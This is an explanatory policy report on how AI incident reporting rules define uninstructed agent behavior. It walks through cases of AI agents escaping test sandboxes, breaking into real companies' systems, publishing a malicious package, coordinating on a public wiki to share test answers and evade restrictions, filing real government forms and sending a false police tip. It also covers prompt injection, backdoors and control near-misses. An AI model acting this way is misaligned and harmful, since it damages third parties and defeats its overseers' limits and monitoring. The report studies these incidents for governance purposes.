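# When must an AI system's uninstructed behavior be reported? Definitions and thresholds in AI incident rules

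## What is an incident reporting regime, and where does uninstructed behavior fit?

An incident reporting regime is a set of rules under which companies or individuals report defined kinds of events to a designated body. In the United States, airlines report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), hospitals report severe incidents to state agencies, and medical device makers report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines such systems in nine industries to see what AI policy could borrow from them.

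By July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting duties for general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses, such as chatbots. California and New York have since passed their own laws. Most events that the European and American laws describe involve harm that has already occurred. But an AI system can do something nobody told it to do without causing harm. Whether anyone must report that behavior depends on how the rules define a reportable event.

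### Agents and the people around them

Agents raise this question most sharply. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take actions toward a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives a similar definition: a model plus the software that gives it tools and lets it take "a range of discretionary actions".

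In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes how an AI agent made a purchase he had not told it to make. He asked the new agent, from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards. The agent found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but he did not tell it to buy them. The agent then went to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip and fees brought the bill to $31.43, and Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. OpenAI's stated rule required the agent to ask the user to confirm any purchase. The company told him that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

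Buying the eggs was an uninstructed action because neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to do it. The operator is whoever sets the agent's task and limits in a given run. (OpenAI sold this agent under the name Operator, but the role is unrelated.) The other three roles are the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who puts it to use; and the user, who gives it requests. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and Fowler was the user. They shared the operator role, since Fowler set the task and OpenAI set the rule about confirmations. A company that tests its own model on its own computers may hold all four roles.

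The meaning of "deployer" is not settled, which matters because a reporting duty has to fall on a specific party. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count anyone who intentionally used the system in a real-world setting as a deployer, so Fowler might be one too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work.

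Nobody had a duty to report the egg incident. It became public because the user wrote for a newspaper. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that the government typically learns about AI failures from media coverage.

### The parts of a regime

A regime that did cover such cases would have to specify which events count, who reports them, who receives the report, how soon it is due, what it must contain, how the rules protect the reporter, and what happens after it is filed.

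The trigger describes the event that creates a duty to report. It includes a threshold for how serious, likely or well-evidenced the event must be. Wei and Heim found that some regimes invite reports of any possible problem, some list reportable types of event, and others set the threshold by outcomes, by the behavior of the system or by breaches of procedure. A harm-based trigger requires that damage has occurred, while a behavior-based trigger requires only that the system acted in a described way. Wei and Heim think it is still unclear which approach suits AI.

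Who reports an incident determines what the authority can learn about it. A developer holds technical records that a user never sees, but the user may be the first to notice the damage. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, only 10% of consumers who had a problem with a product told a government agency, while 81% told the retailer or service provider and 26% told the manufacturer. If people treat AI products the same way, most complaints will reach the company that runs the service but not the authority.

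The main choice about who receives reports is between a regulator, which can punish, and a body that cannot. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, cannot use the reports to take action against the people who sent them, with some exceptions. This protection matters because fear of reprisal is a primary reason individuals stay silent. Companies have similar fears about lawsuits and competitors.

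A reporting deadline depends on how much time the rule allows and when that time starts to run. The starting point can matter more than the time allowed, because a company may need weeks to work out that an odd log entry was an incident.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) is the most developed proposal for what an incident report should contain. It proposes an international form for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The work started from 88 candidate items taken from existing frameworks. Of these, 17 described the harm and only five described the system's tasks, degree of autonomy and outputs, so existing forms offered more ways to record an event's effects on people than the system's behavior.

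The recipient of a report may share the information with other companies, publish it, order an audit, impose a penalty or do nothing.

### From hazard to serious incident

A reporting regime should specify which point on the path to harm triggers a report. Wei and Heim divide this path into four steps, which apply to the egg example as follows. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a tendency to skip confirmations. It becomes a situation when the system operates in an environment where the condition matters, such as a shop account with a saved credit card. If the agent places the order and the card issuer declines the charge, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but did not. If the charge goes through, it is a harm event. Wei and Heim call near misses and harm events "incidents", and the two earlier steps "issues".

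The OECD draws its line later. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or circumstance, or a string of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of at least one of four types:

- injury or harm to the health of people, including mental health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
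- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is anything that "could plausibly lead to" such harm, including near misses. A serious incident involves a more severe form of the same harms, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is more severe still and may exceed a community's capacity to cope.

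The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". An allegation in a public source is enough. A near harm counts only if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm and something outside the system stopped it. For example, it counts when a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then its built-in safeguard worked.

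| Event | Wei and Heim | Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Atherton and McGregor (AI Incident Database) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that could cause harm, before any event | Issue | Hazard | Issue |
| An event that could have caused harm but did not | Incident (near miss) | Hazard | Incident, if an outside factor prevented the harm |
| An event that caused harm | Incident (harm event) | Incident | Incident |
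| An event that caused death or comparable harm | Incident (harm event) | Serious incident | Incident |

The egg purchase counts as an incident in every column. The OECD treats financial harm as harm to property and sets no minimum amount, so $31.43 is enough. The AI Incident Database lists the purchase as number 1028, *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol*. If the card issuer had declined the charge, the agent's behavior would have been the same, but the event would have been only a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the database could have kept it as a near harm.

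Neither definition requires anyone to report anything. The database depends on public submissions, and the OECD leaves each country to decide which incidents and hazards its rules cover.

### What a report is for

The right reporting threshold depends on what the reports are for. One purpose is urgent warning, and an authority that may have to act needs to hear about a dangerous event before anyone has established its cause. A rule with this purpose should therefore cover only severe events but require little evidence. Wei and Heim think a phased duty may suit severe AI incidents, with a company sending a short notice soon after discovery and adding its findings later.

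Learning across firms requires a much lower severity threshold, because most of the useful events do little damage. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. These figures come from medicine. Comparable ones for AI would be hard to produce because, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out, no near-miss system for AI is in wide use. The egg case shows why such reports could still be useful. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why its agent "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, so the company already knew of a pattern that no single customer could have seen. Other developers building shopping agents would have had good reason to want that information.

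Accountability, by contrast, requires a clear trigger for reporting. If a report can lead to a fine, a company needs to know when the duty applies, and a regulator needs to be able to prove that it did. In practice, mandatory duties mostly cover severe harm. Some evidence suggests that they change conduct. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because the duty deterred careless practice.

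These purposes conflict. A company that expects punishment for what it discloses has a reason to disclose less, which leaves less to learn from. Wei and Heim found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, and suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems.

### Reporting, sharing and responding

Some of the learning can take place outside a reporting regime. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, normally one-way notice to an authority after a specific event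 has met defined criteria. Incident response is containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

In the egg case, fixing the confirmation step would be response, warning rival developers that agents sometimes skip such steps would be sharing, and notifying a regulator would be reporting. The distinction matters in practice because companies will contribute less to a sharing group if their contributions can trigger a legal duty to report. Also, a law that requires reports does not by itself provide the government with staff who can act on them.

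The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses and other early signs generally belong in voluntary sharing channels, because broad mandatory triggers would make the important reports hard to find. Its members have an interest in the outcome, since they are among the companies that a mandatory trigger would bind. Experience in other industries partly supports the Forum's position. Wei and Heim found that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, though they add that such systems could be mandatory and that punishing companies for reporting a near miss makes little sense when no harm was done.

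### Crossing a limit without causing harm

A harm-based reporting trigger misses events in which an agent crosses a limit but causes no harm. Several agents reached real outside systems during tests in 2026. If one of them entered another company's system, read a few files and stopped, no one would be injured, no infrastructure would fail and no property would be damaged, unless the cost of the investigation counts as damage. The same behavior could have been serious with different files or a different target.

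The broader definitions cover this case only in part. Under the OECD's definition, it is a hazard if harm was plausible, but that is a matter of judgment, and the company making the judgment may be the one that would have to report. The AI Incident Database's definition requires that an outside factor prevented the harm, and here there was none because the agent stopped on its own. Near-miss rules still concern an injury that almost happened, which may be hard to identify when an agent ignores its limits.

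Sidhu and colleagues compared incident definitions written for policy and found that most, including the OECD's and the one in the EU's AI Act, are based on harm that has occurred. California's law, whose definition New York has adopted, has one category that requires no injury. It covers models that deceive their developer in order to subvert its controls, and it applies only under further conditions. The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA instead defines a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits, whether or not it affects an outside party, but the guidance is voluntary.

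## What did AI agents do in 2026 that nobody had told them to do?

In 2026, AI agents broke into several companies' systems, turned a public website into a message board and filed visa applications with the US State Department. Most of the agents were being tested at the time. The harm ranged from stolen data to nothing measurable, and a reporting rule has to distinguish between such cases. Whether every action was strictly uninstructed is debatable, because some developers had told their agents to attack other targets.

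### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which is commercially available, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

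The agents' task was to solve the exercises in the test. On July 8 they began using a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and searched for them there. According to OpenAI's August technical report, between July 11 and 13 agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

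In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. They used one account to relay and stage their activity and another to store data, and they only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI said the episode did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, an AI-assisted monitoring system spotted the intrusion, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its data. On July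 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on July 20 the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service meant to supply them with software packages. By late May, an internal team had noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, reported a flaw to the software's maker on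 July 6 and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages between agents were, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

A rule that required reports only after harm would probably not have applied before July 11. Agents had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI describes no resulting damage. A rule based on behavior could have applied by May 26, when staff saw agents reach the internet against the rules. An earlier report might not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI's responders looked at the June alert and let the run continue. But it could have helped the two companies work out sooner what had happened. For four days, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous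 agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, and OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services but not that they had reached another company.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their review focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier training incidents, so most of what the public knows about May and June comes from OpenAI.

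### Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. On July 27 it notified Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, and contacted the affected organizations. When it published its findings on July 30, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

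The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic checked those in August and found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It disclosed the fourth incident on September 9 and said it had now notified everyone affected.

All four incidents began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine belonging to a made-up organization and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. The models then did the following:

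- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's September account adds that it deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into a database.
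- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it tried and failed to abort its task. This was the January incident.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behavior and its developer's intentions). The models had false information about their surroundings, and their written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were misaligned. They had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued,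 stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

This reversal shows the risk of using "misalignment" as a reporting trigger, since the same events would have been classified one way in July and another in September. If the trigger had been an agent's entry into a system without the system owner's permission, the classification would have stayed the same, and Anthropic could have made it within a day or two of starting its search.

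### Similar cases at other organizations

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI had another incident on July 29 during a capture-the-flag test with Irregular, according to CyberScoop. This was eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach and two days after Anthropic told Irregular about its own cases.

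In a routine cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. The Record reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Because AISI had authorized the internet access, a rule that covers only agents escaping their environment would miss this case.

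### The message board on a German wiki

The agents in these cases were taking tests of hacking ability, which might be expected to produce hacking. The wiki case is harder to explain that way. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a summary of the original research report, describes the agents' task as a web research benchmark with supposedly controlled access to the internet.

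Starting in May 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, to exchange messages about their tasks. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. They shared test answers and discussed how to get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid notice.

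The site's moderator, the person most directly affected, noticed spam on June 2 and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand. Business Today (2026) estimates the work at tens of hours. The agents responded to the deletions by creating backup pages. Researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. One outside expert called this a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disputed that description.

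The case became public on September 4, when Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a story based on the work of a small group of outside researchers. The group had found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. It linked them to OpenAI because about half the agents used names that suggested the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly afterward. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

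OpenAI confirmed the case the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behavior and promised to publish a framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

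The moderator's lost evenings were a small harm compared with those covered by most reporting laws, but the agents' behavior was much more serious. Thousands of agents had coordinated in public to cheat on tests and evade limits, and some kept going while a person tried to stop them. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, argued in Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that OpenAI should have reported the case immediately.

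Other people then looked for similar activity. Axios reported that volunteers had traced likely agent messages to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, but could not link most of the messages to any company. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described traces from as early as March 6 on a web security service, along with three attempts to hack public data providers, and linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI's agents. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable and colleagues, 2026) described failed attacks on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national library and archives. Cable and colleagues found no case in which an agent had obtained non-public information.

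These findings are weaker evidence than a developer's own logs. An outsider can read what an agent posted but usually cannot tell who was running it or what instructions it had. Nobody can establish from a web archive alone that an action was uninstructed, which is one reason a reporting regime that relies on outsiders would leave many cases unresolved.

### Visa applications and other unwanted forms

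On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of less severe cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four types: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies.

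In the best-known case, Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the practice environments had failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that nobody had processed any of the applications when the problem was discovered. In another case, an agent sent a false tip about a homicide to the police in Philadelphia.

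Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, but withheld the organizations' names from the public, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the company also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. The White House's AI task force responded by demanding that companies disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately, which it called "not optional".

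A rule that requires each event to meet a severity threshold on its own will miss some patterns of failure. A single visa application that nobody processes harms no one in particular and looks like a clerical error, but twenty of them, three months apart, point to a fault that Anthropic had not fixed or perhaps had not seen.

### The probing of Epoch AI's website

In October, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated members of its staff, but they did not reach any private data. The agents were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether models behave as their developers intend, run by the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes three events involving Trajectory Labs in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

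Trajectory Labs was testing the agents as a third party, a role that reporting rules don't usually name. A law that binds only the developers of large models would place no duty on the organization running the test, even though it is likely to have the most direct knowledge of what the agents did. Anthropic's cases with Irregular raise the same problem, although there Anthropic had the transcripts and took on the job of notifying people.

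### Common features of the cases

Nearly all of the confirmed cases arose in testing or training. Developers usually switch off safeguards for cybersecurity tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the protections on their public products would have caught or blocked most of this behavior. But the searches concentrated on test and training records, so they were more likely to find cases there. The pattern therefore does not prove that agents behave better in ordinary use, where the unrequested egg purchase of 2025 happened to a paying customer.

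In several cases, the agents' environment did not work as planned. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had an unintended internet connection, and the visa agents' practice sites did not load. In May, some of OpenAI's agents had tasks that required files they could not access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the topics in its explanation of the breach. The AISI case shows that agents can also exceed their limits when the environment works as intended.

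The victim detected the Hugging Face breach, and outside researchers exposed the wiki case. Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents by searching old records, and it searched only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure. A company that never searches will have little to report, so the number of cases a company has disclosed is a poor guide to how its agents behave.

Nolan found that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and California's law did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. European rules may have applied, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the wiki case does not fit neatly into either reporting category of the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed. The table lists the main cases.

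| Case | Harm to outsiders | Setting | How it came to light | Did a law compel disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | Stolen credentials, data and code; misuse of accounts on four other services | Test | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Not in the US; EU rules may apply |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases, from January | Break-ins at several organizations; stolen data and deleted records | Test | Anthropic searched its records | None identified |
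| Meta and Google cases | Entry into real companies' systems | Test | The companies confirmed it | None identified |
| AISI case | Unsanctioned actions against people and organizations | Test | AISI found it | None identified |
| Wiki case, from May | Tens of hours of a moderator's time | Test | Outside researchers published it | Not in the US; the European Commission received a report |
| Visa applications, May and August | None known | Test | Anthropic disclosed it | None identified; the White House demand came later |
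| Epoch AI website, October | Probing and impersonation, but no access to private data | Test | Epoch AI published a report | None identified |

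## When is an action uninstructed, and must it also be unexplained?

On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a definition that depends on what an AI agent did, whether or not any damage followed. They call the event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the current administration's term for advanced AI. As NIST, NSA and CISA define it, a control incident has four elements:

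- One or more agents took an action.
- Neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.
- The action compromised a limit, meaning an "explicit or implicit" policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight.
- The action was significant.

The guidance is voluntary, so it does not require developers to notify the government of a control incident, though doing so is one of its ten recommended practices. The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes a particular focus on models that are not yet deployed or that run with reduced safeguards. The definition of a control incident is broader and covers development, testing and ordinary use. Its wording matters because a legislature that wanted a behavior-based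 trigger could copy it.

Other definitions still start from harm. At NIST's workshop in May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) offered a working definition of an "AI-induced incident" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system had "caused harm". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". An agent that seized an internal server and then did nothing with it might meet neither definition, but it would probably meet the October definition. NIST's report on the workshop, published in November, also keeps the harm-based approach, covering attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

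### Limits, directions and significance

The word "implicit" makes the definition much broader. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases, for example, the company had not told the models which systems were off limits. If only written limits counted, it could have argued that its models had broken none. But the prompts described a fictional target and a network with no internet access, and most people would infer that real companies were off limits.

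Implicit limits are awkward as a legal test because the best evidence of what the operator meant comes from the operator, which may also be the company that would have to report. The guidance advises operators to state the task's scope and any restrictions in the agent's instructions. Operators that do so will have fewer implicit limits to dispute.

It can also be hard to decide what an operator directed an agent to do. In July, Anthropic wrote that a capture-the-flag exercise is by design an instruction to attack an external system, so attacking one "was in line with the task Claude had been given". The attacks were instructed if described that way, but not if described more narrowly as attacks on particular companies that nobody had chosen as targets. The federal definition doesn't specify how narrowly to describe an action. The narrow description fits the definition's purpose better, because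 a company could otherwise present almost any misbehavior as a way of pursuing the assigned task.

A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The operator sets the limit, so an agent can break it without leaving the operator's own systems. For example, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal services several days before they broke into Hugging Face. A rule using the federal definition could have applied when they took over that service, provided OpenAI recognized its own agents as the cause.

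The agencies do not define "significant". They suggest that severity depends on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. They advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work.

Whether the cases Anthropic disclosed in October qualify depends partly on what "significant" means. Anthropic reported that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes these as limits on length. Evading a length limit may meet the other three elements, but it is hard to call significant unless the limit protected something. The false murder tip is a better candidate. Stan reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the police no name or contact details and wrote that it recalled "seeing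 someone matching the description in the area". Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, so the tip might not qualify if significance means impact. It surely qualifies if significance means the seriousness of the act, since Claude gave false evidence to a homicide investigation.

### Why following an attacker counts as following instructions

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent treats it as a command. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately builds into a model and that a particular cue triggers. Either can make an agent do something its operator would never have wanted, such as sending private files to a stranger. Because somebody directed the action, NIST, NSA and CISA class it as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

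This unusual use of "instructed" separates problems that need different responses. After an injection, the operator has to find the planted text and warn other likely targets. An uninstructed action has no attacker behind it, so the fault lies in the model, its training or its surroundings. Raunak and Cihon had already listed prompt injection among attacks on AI systems. Google's slides on responding to AI crises likewise list prompt injection separately from an agent that draws a wrong inference and takes the wrong action.

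Injections are excluded, but an injected agent can do as much damage as one that acts on its own, so a law that covered only control incidents would need a separate rule for attacks. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safeguards) as well as at agents that cross limits unprompted.

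An attacker may direct only some of an agent's actions. Suppose an attacker's hidden text tells an agent to copy a file, and the agent also deletes the log that recorded the copying. The attacker did not direct the deletion, so it might be a control incident on its own. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause", which allows this reading but does not require it.

The exclusion also makes the definition depend partly on causes. An investigator who sees that an agent has copied a password file must check what the agent had read beforehand to be sure the act was uninstructed. Ruling out a backdoor may be harder, because unwanted behavior that a model learned by accident in training can look the same from outside. A rule with a short reporting deadline would therefore have to allow reports that an action was apparently uninstructed.

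### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that actually or imminently jeopardize, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. It also covers breaches, or imminent threats of breaches, of the law or of an organization's rules on security and acceptable use. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target. NIST's main guide to incident response was written for cybersecurity incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists several roles that AI can play in an incident, and only "victim or target" meets the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident.

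Cybersecurity incidents and control incidents can overlap. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident and OpenAI had a control incident. A human who steals a database causes only a cybersecurity incident. Control incidents can also occur outside computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery in unauthorized ways, contacts outsiders without permission or makes an unauthorized payment.

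The visa applications show why the difference matters for reporting. According to Hoefer, the State Department said its systems were never compromised. A duty limited to compromised systems would have missed the applications, even though the agents had left a practice environment and entered a live government process. A company could try to close this gap by relying on the second part of the cybersecurity definition and writing acceptable use policies that apply to agents. The scope of the duty would then depend on how each company wrote its policies.

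### Control near-misses

The agencies define a control near-miss as an event that did not result in a control incident "but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". In medicine or aviation, a near miss usually means that someone almost got hurt. A control near-miss means that an agent almost broke a significant limit, even if breaking it would not have hurt anyone.

If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and a firewall stops it, the event is probably a near-miss because the limit held. If the agent gets through, the event may be a control incident even if the agent does nothing further.

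Faults that no agent exploits are harder to classify. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had an internet connection that the company did not know about. A test run in which the model never used the connection could still count as a near-miss, since the model might use it in the next run. But the risk was "reasonably foreseeable" only to someone who knew about the connection, and the definition does not specify whose foresight counts. With hindsight, a company might find that one wrong setting had caused thousands of near-misses.

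Hoefer argues that near-misses are worth collecting because they show which controls repeatedly come close to failing, and notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing them with the three agencies. There may be many near-misses, since the agencies advise developers to design security controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses.

### Four separate tests

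People often use "uninstructed", "unauthorized", "unexpected" and "unexplained" as if they meant the same thing. Each compares the agent's action with something different.

An action is **uninstructed** if nobody directed it. The evidence is mainly in the agent's orders and in whatever else it read.

An action is **unauthorized** if it falls outside the agent's permissions. If an agent with permission to edit a document corrects a spelling mistake nobody mentioned, the correction is uninstructed but authorized. Permission to use a tool does not cover everything the tool makes possible. In the AISI case, for example, the agents had permission to go online, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts their later actions as "unsanctioned" because they went beyond the intended scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its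 43 runs.

An action is **unexpected** if it falls outside what someone predicted. Drug trials use a version of this test, which compares a patient's reaction with those already on record. For AI, whether an action counts as unexpected depends on who made the prediction and how specific it was. Anthropic wrote in September that it had already described milder forms of its models' recklessness and biased reasoning in system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. The type of behavior was therefore expected, but not its severity. If a law required reports only of unexpected behavior, a developer could reduce what it had to report by publishing a list of everything its model might do.

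An action is **unexplained** if nobody has established its cause. Unlike the other three tests, this one can give a different result long after the event, as investigators learn more.

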